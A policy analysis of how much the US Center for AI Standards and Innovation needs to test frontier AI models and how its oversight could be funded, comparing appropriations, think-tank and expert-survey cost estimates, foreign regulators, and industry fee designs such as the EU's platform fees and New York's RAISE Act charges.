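The US government's main body for testing frontier AI models had about $15 million to spend in fiscal 2026. The more reasonable comparisons with older regulators imply a budget at least three times as large.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards. CAISI tests whether AI models could help with dangerous activities such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and works with companies on voluntary standards. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most budget documents still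 use the name CAISI.

### What Congress has offered CAISI

| CAISI's annual funding | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | up to 10 |
| Fiscal 2026 with half of a two-year loan | about 15 |
| House committee's bill, each year from 2027 to 2032 | 20 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 |
| Amendment to the House bill, withdrawn | 100 |

The loan was $10 million from a government technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. NIST (2026) lists the 2027 request as $28 million instead of $27 million, probably because the higher figure includes about $0.9 million of adjustments to existing programs.

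The request would add $16.1 million for CAISI and 34 posts for AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). That is about $472,000 per post, including any non-staff costs. At the same rate, $15 million would pay for about 32 people, so the new posts would roughly double CAISI's workforce. This is an estimate, because some of the 34 might work elsewhere in NIST.

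In June 2026 the committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year, though the money itself would have to come from a separate appropriation. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many top technical experts CAISI could hire.

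A procedural rule also kept the amount down. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that House bills can't exceed a funding ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and that the ceiling for CAISI was $20 million.

The House Science Committee expanded CAISI's work to include standards for AI agents, research on how to explain models' behaviour, and assessments of how far AI can do AI research by itself, according to the committee's list of amendments.

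Congress still hasn't settled spending for fiscal 2027, which began in October. A temporary funding law runs until 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually keep agencies' funding close to the previous year's appropriation. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so without new money CAISI could have closer to $10 million than $15 million this year.

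CAISI has problems besides money. In April its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now fills in. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. Two former officials said CAISI was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told ABC News that political pressure could alter or suppress CAISI's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

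### Testers and regulators

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models and advise their governments, but they aren't regulators and can't make a company submit a model or delay its release. Transformer reports that CAISI had little influence in June when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models.

The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies a budget of just under $90 million. It has more than three times CAISI's staff, or roughly 100 or more people if CAISI has about 32. ABC News reports a similar funding ratio, putting CAISI's $10 million appropriation at about an eighth of the British budget.

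The extra money seems to have led to more findings. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have given its findings to the government privately, so this comparison is incomplete.

The EU's AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. In 2024 the Commission planned to give it about 140 staff, though some of them promote the use of AI instead of overseeing developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

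New York and California also have legal powers over frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue developers. Neither state approves models before release, so these offices need far fewer technical staff than a body that tests models.

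### The Institute for Progress estimate

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank on innovation policy, estimated the resources CAISI would need for the work the government had already given it. IFP took most of the tasks from the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy, whose recommendations aren't legally binding. It estimated the staff and other costs for each task after talking to people at leading AI testing organisations, and compared its figures with staffing at bodies like the British institute.

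IFP's "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It would run basic tests on new American and foreign models, write baseline standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. An "equipped" CAISI would cost $84 million and do everything in the plan, including testing more models more often, working with intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects, and helping run a centre where banks, utilities and other companies could share warnings about AI-enabled attacks.

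The table breaks down the $84 million. IFP gives the first four amounts and the total, and the others follow from the percentages it uses.

| Equipped CAISI | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
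| Leadership and support staff | about 12.7 |
| Extra overhead, 10% of staff costs | about 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs and overhead | about 7.1 |
| Computing, 8% of staff costs and overhead | about 5.7 |
| Total | 84 |

IFP estimates that each employee costs about $350,000 a year. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's other internal costs. It uses the same figure for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

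If each employee costs $350,000, the equipped CAISI would have about 185 people and the limited one about 57. The equipped CAISI's full $84 million comes to $454,000 per employee, almost the same as at the SEC.

Some of the assumptions may make the $84 million total too high. The 1.8 multiplier already includes NIST's internal costs, so the extra 10% for overhead may count some of them twice. Without that 10%, the total would be about $76 million. The table also implies one leader or support worker for every four other employees, although IFP says it assumed one for every six to ten. Using one for every six would lower the $84 million to about $79 million.

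Other assumptions may make the estimate too low. IFP expects other agencies, such as the Department of Energy, to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, so part of the cost would appear in their budgets. It also expects companies and outside researchers to do much of the work on general abilities and hidden backdoors.

The estimate of $5.7 million a year for CAISI's computing is also doubtful, because testing AI agents on long tasks could require far more. If CAISI needed five times as much, the total would rise to $107 million.

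IFP also expects a test to last many years before it needs a major update, so the engineers who build the first set could later move to other work. That seems optimistic when models are improving so quickly. If tests become too easy after a year or two, CAISI will need the engineers permanently to build new ones, and will have to find other people to run the tests.

### The British comparison

IFP also calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if its share of US government spending matched the UK institute's share of UK government spending. That is ten times the cost of an equipped CAISI.

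IFP's figure looks too high. The British government spends about $1.7 trillion a year, so an institute with just under $90 million gets about 0.005% of it. The same share of the US federal government's roughly $7 trillion would be about $360 million. IFP's figure would be about right if the British total covered only departments' day-to-day budgets, but those leave out most pensions, benefits and debt interest, which the American total includes, so the two wouldn't be comparable.

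Even $360 million isn't a good estimate of what CAISI needs, because testing a model takes the same work in a small country as in a large one. A government's total spending is also a poor measure of the size of its country's AI industry, just as Hong Kong's population was a poor measure of the industry its regulators oversee and made them look oversized.

### Where the money could come from

The simplest way to fund CAISI is for Congress to appropriate more money. The administration's $27 million request would pay for little more than the limited version. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before the spring releases of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at cyberattacks.

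NIST could also move money from its other research. IFP reports that about 70% of NIST's main research account, then roughly $1.1 billion, is flexible. But the administration wants to cut that account to $729 million in 2027, and only part of the cut comes from ending one-off projects. Raising CAISI's budget from $27 million to $84 million would then take about 11% of the remaining flexible money away from other research.

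Smaller options include letting other agencies pay CAISI for tests or lend it staff, but IFP doubts that these would be enough to support even a limited CAISI. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation that could accept money from companies and charities for projects such as fellowships. The foundation would need strong safeguards if its donors included companies whose models CAISI tests.

### How many people does it take to test one model?

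IFP estimates the cost of a whole organisation. Stein and colleagues also asked 11 experts to estimate the staff and time needed for each part of an audit of a single model. The experts answered in the first half of 2024, but their answers include a forecast for one to three years later, assuming that AI is still high-risk.

The experts thought some parts would need very little work. One to three people could run standard automated tests in a week. But four kinds of evaluation would each take 10 to 100 people for a month:

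- having experts in fields such as biology and nuclear weapons probe the model for dangerous knowledge;
- trying to draw out dangerous abilities or tendencies, such as deception or copying itself to other computers;
- studying how people behave when they use the model;
- assessing its effects on society.

In 2024, by the experts' estimate, fewer than five people for a month were enough to study how people use a model.

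Adding up the forecasts gives the total work for one model. A person-month is one person's full-time work for a month.

| Part of the audit | Low, person-months | High, person-months |
|---|---|---|
| The company's management and risk procedures | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| Training data | 2.7 | 9.5 |
| The four largest evaluations | 40.0 | 400.0 |
| Other model tests, judging results and project management | 6.7 | 28.8 |
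| Cybersecurity | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| Total | 54.1 | 456.1 |

At $350,000 per person per year, the audit would cost between $1.6 million and $13.3 million. The high figure is somewhat more than the FDA's average cost per new drug application. The range for each part of the audit is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the right answer, but the parts are unlikely to all fall at the low end or all at the high end, so the likely total falls in a narrower range.

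If each of the four largest evaluations takes 30 people a month, and everything else adds 30 person-months, the audit would take 150 person-months (12.5 person-years) and cost about $4.4 million.

If five developers each release four major models a year, auditing all 20 would take 250 full-time staff and cost $88 million a year. The experts' low figures give 90 staff and $32 million, and their high figures give 760 staff and $266 million.

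An annual average doesn't show how many staff the busiest months would require. The four largest evaluations of one model would occupy 120 people if done in the same month. A team of 250 could handle two releases at once, but if all five developers each released a model in the same month, the regulator would need 600 people for those evaluations alone. Evaluations of the other three models would have to wait unless the regulator could bring in outside experts.

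Testing may have become harder since the survey. IFP notes that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, so testers have to try several set-ups to learn what it can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. AI tools could do some of this reading, but testers would still have to check the results.

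If a new model is only slightly better than the last one, a regulator could skip the full audit and repeat only the tests most likely to give a different result. If half of the 20 models needed only a fifth of the usual work, the total would fall from 250 staff to 150.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside experts now work inside AI companies, more like bank examiners than product testers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report.

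In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed area of work. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors with this kind of access can learn things that testing a finished model wouldn't reveal, such as how a company uses AI in its own research or whether staff follow its safety rules. But they can't order a company to fix a serious problem, and redactions can hide the evidence behind a finding, as they did in METR's October report on Anthropic.

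METR took no payment from Anthropic for that report, which made it more independent than a paid assessor, but someone else had to cover its costs. Goodfire is a company, so it would have a conflict of interest if much of its income came from OpenAI.

If the government employed its own assessors instead, placing six at each of five developers would cost about $10.5 million a year at IFP's rate, a small part of a regulator's budget.

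### Why the two methods give different answers

The estimates from tasks are mostly in the lower part of the range from older regulators, but the two ranges overlap.

| Estimate | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited CAISI | about 57 | $26 million |
| IFP, equipped CAISI | about 185 | $84 million |
| Expert survey, 20 models, low | 90 | $32 million |
| Expert survey, 20 models, worked example | 250 | $88 million |
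| Expert survey, 20 models, high | 760 | $266 million |
| Reasonable comparisons with older regulators | 150–1,200 | $50–600 million |

Much of the gap comes from what each estimate covers. IFP's estimate includes testing, standards and advice, but not licensing or enforcement. The older agencies also employ people who process applications, inspect companies, write binding rules and defend decisions in court. The survey covers running tests and judging the results, but not inventing new tests. The costs this report bases on the survey also exclude computing.

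A rough budget for an AI regulator can combine the two sources. The regulator could have 250 people to test 20 models and about 70 to develop tests and standards, which is what IFP's $24.6 million would pay for. Ten inspectors at each of five developers would add 50 people, and another 50 could write rules and handle legal cases, but these last two numbers are guesses. At IFP's full cost of $454,000 each, the total of 420 people would cost about $191 million a year.

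That estimate is well within the range from older regulators, but each part of it is tied to a task, so readers can question it piece by piece. The total depends most on the assumption that each of the four largest evaluations needs 30 people. With 10 people per evaluation, the regulator would need about 290 staff in total, costing $130 million; with 100, it would need about 890, costing $400 million.

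## Could AI developers be charged for their own oversight?

In 2027, New York will start charging large AI developers for the cost of overseeing them, and the EU already charges the biggest online platforms for their supervision. The US federal government pays for CAISI with public money, and would need a new law to impose a levy on developers.

### What to charge for

A regulator could bill developers by the hour, charge for each model they submit, or collect a yearly fee. The yearly fee could be the same for every developer or depend on a developer's revenue or the computing power it uses for training.

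| Charge | Who pays most | What it encourages | Stability of income | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Developers whose models take longest to review | Clear, complete submissions | Low, because work comes in bursts | Skip optional meetings with the regulator |
| Per model | Developers with the most releases | Fewer, larger releases | Low | Present a new model as an update |
| Flat yearly fee | Everyone equally | Mergers | High until a developer leaves | Stay below the size at which the fee applies |
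| Share of revenue | Developers with the highest sales | Little change if the rate is low | Depends on sales and prices | Book sales through another company |
| Computing power | Developers that train the most | Efficient training | Depends on training plans | Train abroad or under another company's name |

Hourly billing makes the developer of a complicated model pay for the extra work. At IFP's full cost of $454,000 per employee and the NRC's 1,481 billable hours a year, the rate would be about $307 an hour. An audit that took 12.5 person-years would cost $5.7 million. But the regulator couldn't easily bill any one company for inventing new tests, and developers might ask for less advice if every meeting cost them money.

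If developers submitted 20 models a year, a fee of $4.2 million per model would raise $84 million. If they submitted 15, income would drop to $63 million, though the regulator would still need most of its staff. Companies would also pay nothing for models they use internally and never submit.

A charge on computing power would cover unreleased models. But a developer that used less computing power to train an equally dangerous model would pay less. If the charge applied only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it would not cover most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

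The regulator's legal powers also limit the choice of fee. Developers can decline to have CAISI test their models, and hourly or per-model charges would give them a reason to decline. A yearly fee avoids this because developers owe it whether or not they submit a model.

### Raising $84 million or $850 million

Suppose five developers have combined AI revenue of $120 billion a year. The two largest bring in $68 billion and $40 billion, based on the recent annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively. The other three are hypothetical.

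The table shows what each developer would pay towards the $84 million cost of IFP's equipped CAISI, and towards the $850 million figure from IFP's comparison with British spending. The larger figure is probably too high for a budget, but it shows how each type of fee would work if the bill were large.

| Developer's revenue | Flat fee, $84 million total | Revenue levy, $84 million total | Flat fee, $850 million total | Revenue levy, $850 million total |
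|---|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | $16.8 million | $47.6 million | $170 million | $481.7 million |
| $40 billion | $16.8 million | $28.0 million | $170 million | $283.3 million |
| $8 billion | $16.8 million | $5.6 million | $170 million | $56.7 million |
| $3.5 billion | $16.8 million | $2.45 million | $170 million | $24.8 million |
| $0.5 billion | $16.8 million | $0.35 million | $170 million | $3.5 million |

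The flat fee would cost the largest developer 0.02% of its revenue under the smaller budget and 0.25% under the larger one. The smallest would pay 3.4% or 34%, and the higher rate would probably drive it out of business.

With the revenue levy, every developer pays 0.07% or 0.71% of its revenue. If a company passed the whole cost on to its customers, a $20 monthly subscription would go up by 1.4 or 14 cents.

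The levy is more vulnerable than the flat fee to the loss of a large payer. If any one of the five developers left, the flat fee for the others would rise by 25%, to $21 million or $212.5 million. Under the levy, losing the smallest developer would raise the other bills by 0.4%, but losing the largest would more than double them. The developer with $40 billion in revenue would then pay $64.6 million instead of $28 million, or $653.8 million instead of $283.3 million.

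That assumes the departing company's customers stop buying AI. If they all moved to the other four developers, total revenue would still be $120 billion and the rate wouldn't change. A merger wouldn't change the rate either. Under a flat fee, though, the merged company would pay once instead of twice, and its competitors would make up the difference.

The regulator should set its budget first and then calculate the rate needed to fund it. At a fixed rate of 0.07% of revenue, its yearly income from OpenAI and Anthropic would have risen from $51 million to $76 million as their combined revenue grew in the third quarter of 2026, even if they had no more models to test. A price war could cut that income just as quickly.

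The law would also have to define revenue, because Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through partners differently. If the largest developer in the example no longer counted $8 billion of sales as revenue, its bill would fall by $2.6 million under the smaller budget or $26 million under the larger one. The other four developers would have to pay that amount instead.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

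The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the European Commission to charge platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU for their supervision. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the services. It then adjusts each share for the service's number of users and the number of days it was supervised that year, according to the fee rules reproduced on Eurlexa.

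The Act also limits each company's fee to 0.05% of its previous year's worldwide profit (Euronews, 2025). A company that makes a loss pays nothing, and more profitable companies cover its share. Meta and TikTok objected to this, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). A similar limit would work badly for AI, because a developer could take in billions in revenue, spend even more on chips and pay nothing for its oversight.

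The European Commission has collected the fees it charged. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the 2025 total at €54.8 million, and every company paid on time. Meta expected to pay €11 million of the previous year's €58.2 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

The Commission spent only €42.6 million of the €58.2 million meant for work in 2025. About half of the €15.7 million surplus came from staff costs, because the Commission recruited 80 people later than planned. It had the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff on the work that the fees cover. It will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

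### Why the EU lost in court

The platforms counted their users in different ways, and some wanted their figures kept secret. The Commission therefore made its own estimates with data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' own reported numbers.

In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could use one method to count every company's users. But the Commission had attached the method to its individual fee decisions, and the court ruled that the method belonged in a *delegated act*, which is a type of general rule. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting one, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object to it. The Commission couldn't skip those checks because user numbers determine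 each company's fee.

The court annulled TikTok's 2023 fee and, in a parallel case, the fees for Facebook and Instagram. It didn't order refunds, because the companies still had a duty to pay and the Commission could have lost the money it needed for supervision. The annulled fee decisions stay in effect until the Commission replaces them, for at most 12 months after the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the two cases, *Digital Services Act* (2025).

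The court didn't rule on TikTok's other objections, including one about the limit based on profits. By March 2026 both judgments were under appeal, and companies including Google, Amazon and Zalando had brought further cases, making eleven in all. In the newer cases, the companies dispute how the Commission counts users and whether it can use the profits of a whole corporate group, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

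The Commission has no plans to charge a similar fee under its competition law for large technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

### Britain's fee under the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, recover the cost of its online safety work from the companies it regulates. Ofcom bases the fees on worldwide revenue from services the Act covers. Companies with at least £250 million of this revenue must pay, unless they earn less than £10 million of it in the UK. The first charging year began in April 2026.

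Ofcom's fee is closer than the EU's to the revenue levy in the worked example. It doesn't require an estimate of user numbers, and a large company has to pay it even if it makes a loss. But companies that earn money from several services still have to work out how much comes from the ones Ofcom regulates.

### New York's charge on AI developers

New York's AI safety law lets the state charge developers for its oversight office. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the Department of Financial Services to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

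The law doesn't specify how to calculate each developer's share. If the office had ten staff and cost $3.5 million a year, five developers could pay $700,000 each. If the state divided the bill by revenue instead, the largest developer in the worked example would pay about $2 million and the smallest about $15,000. Both methods could count as pro rata. The office can write rules, and it should use them to settle the question before it sends out bills, to avoid a defeat like the EU's.

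The charge applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that, together with their affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that kept all its models below the computing threshold would pay nothing, however capable the models were.

A large developer can't legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without registering and paying its share. The office can recover any unpaid amount and fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register. That fine adds up to $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the legal ban is the stronger deterrent.

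The office is still very small. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Developers have to register by 1 January 2027. In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). That unit is separate from the oversight office, and it isn't clear whether developers will have to pay for it too.

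Other American proposals differ on fees. An early version of California's SB 1047 would have let a new state body charge developers when they submitted safety certifications, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. California's later law, SB 53, has no such fee, and the House committee's bill for CAISI relies on appropriations.

### Would fees make an AI regulator stronger?

Fees could give a regulator steadier funding than CAISI gets from annual appropriations. They could also pay for more testers when developers release more models. Both benefits depend on the law letting the regulator spend what it collects. The EU reserves its platform fees for supervision, whereas Congress sets the SEC's budget every year regardless of how much its fees could raise.

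Fairness is also an argument for charging AI companies, since they profit from products whose risks fall partly on other people. But some of the work in IFP's plan, such as following foreign AI projects, has little to do with any one American developer. American companies could reasonably object to paying for that work. The NRC, for comparison, doesn't charge its licensees for its international work.

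A more serious objection is that an AI regulator would depend on very few companies for funding. Under the revenue levy in the worked example, the largest developer would provide 57% and the two largest 90%. The FDA, by contrast, collects annual fees on nearly 3,000 drug products. A company that pays more than half of a regulator's budget could threaten to fight the fee in court or lobby against it, even if it could never buy a favourable decision.

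Fees could also lead the regulator to work to the industry's timetable. Anthropic's sales are about $185 million a day, so the entire $84 million budget equals less than half a day of sales. If the regulator could delay a release, developers might pay much more in return for short deadlines. The FDA agreed to deadlines in return for drug fees, and drugs it approved just before those deadlines later had more safety problems.

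A permanent levy with no promised deadlines would give developers less to bargain over than a law that expires every few years, like the drug fee law.

### Safeguards

Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI safety institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. If taxpayers contributed $30 million of an $84 million budget, the levy in the worked example would fall from 0.07% to 0.045%. If the largest developer then stopped paying, the regulator would have $53.4 million until it could raise the rate, compared with $36.4 million if it relied on fees alone. A reserve like the FDA's would give the regulator time to adjust.

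To stop Congress from replacing public money with fees, the law could set a minimum public contribution, as the drug fee law does. But if Congress provided less than the minimum, the law could reduce the fees in proportion instead of cutting them all off. If Congress provided $27 million rather than $30 million, the regulator could collect 10% less from developers, or $48.6 million instead of $54 million.

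The money should go into a common pool, so that no company pays the people who examine it. Stein and colleagues also suggest a pool of auditors, with each audit assigned to a firm that has the right expertise. They cite an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a similar idea on pollution audits. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pooled payment alone.

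The levy could exempt small developers at little cost to the others. If it applied only to each developer's revenue above $1 billion, the smallest company in the example would pay nothing and the largest would pay $48.7 million instead of $47.6 million. Charging only for revenue above the threshold also avoids a sudden jump in cost. If every company with revenue above $500 million owed a flat fee of $16.8 million, a company could owe the whole fee because its revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million.

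Finally, the law should contain the formula for dividing the cost of oversight among companies, or specify who sets it and how. Officials then have less room to favour a company, and companies have fewer grounds to sue. The formula should also ensure that the regulator earns the same amount whether it judges a model safe or dangerous.

### The NIST Foundation

Companies could also support CAISI voluntarily through a non-profit NIST Foundation, which IFP wants Congress to create by passing the EPIC Act. IFP thinks the foundation would be useful for large joint projects with industry, which are hard to run under ordinary government funding rules.

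IFP says the foundation would supplement public funding and that CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. Donors could stop giving at any time, including after a critical report, whereas a company that owes a levy has to keep paying. A developer that gives nothing would also benefit as much as one that gives millions.

The foundation wouldn't help CAISI soon in any case. Members of Congress introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in the current one, which ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
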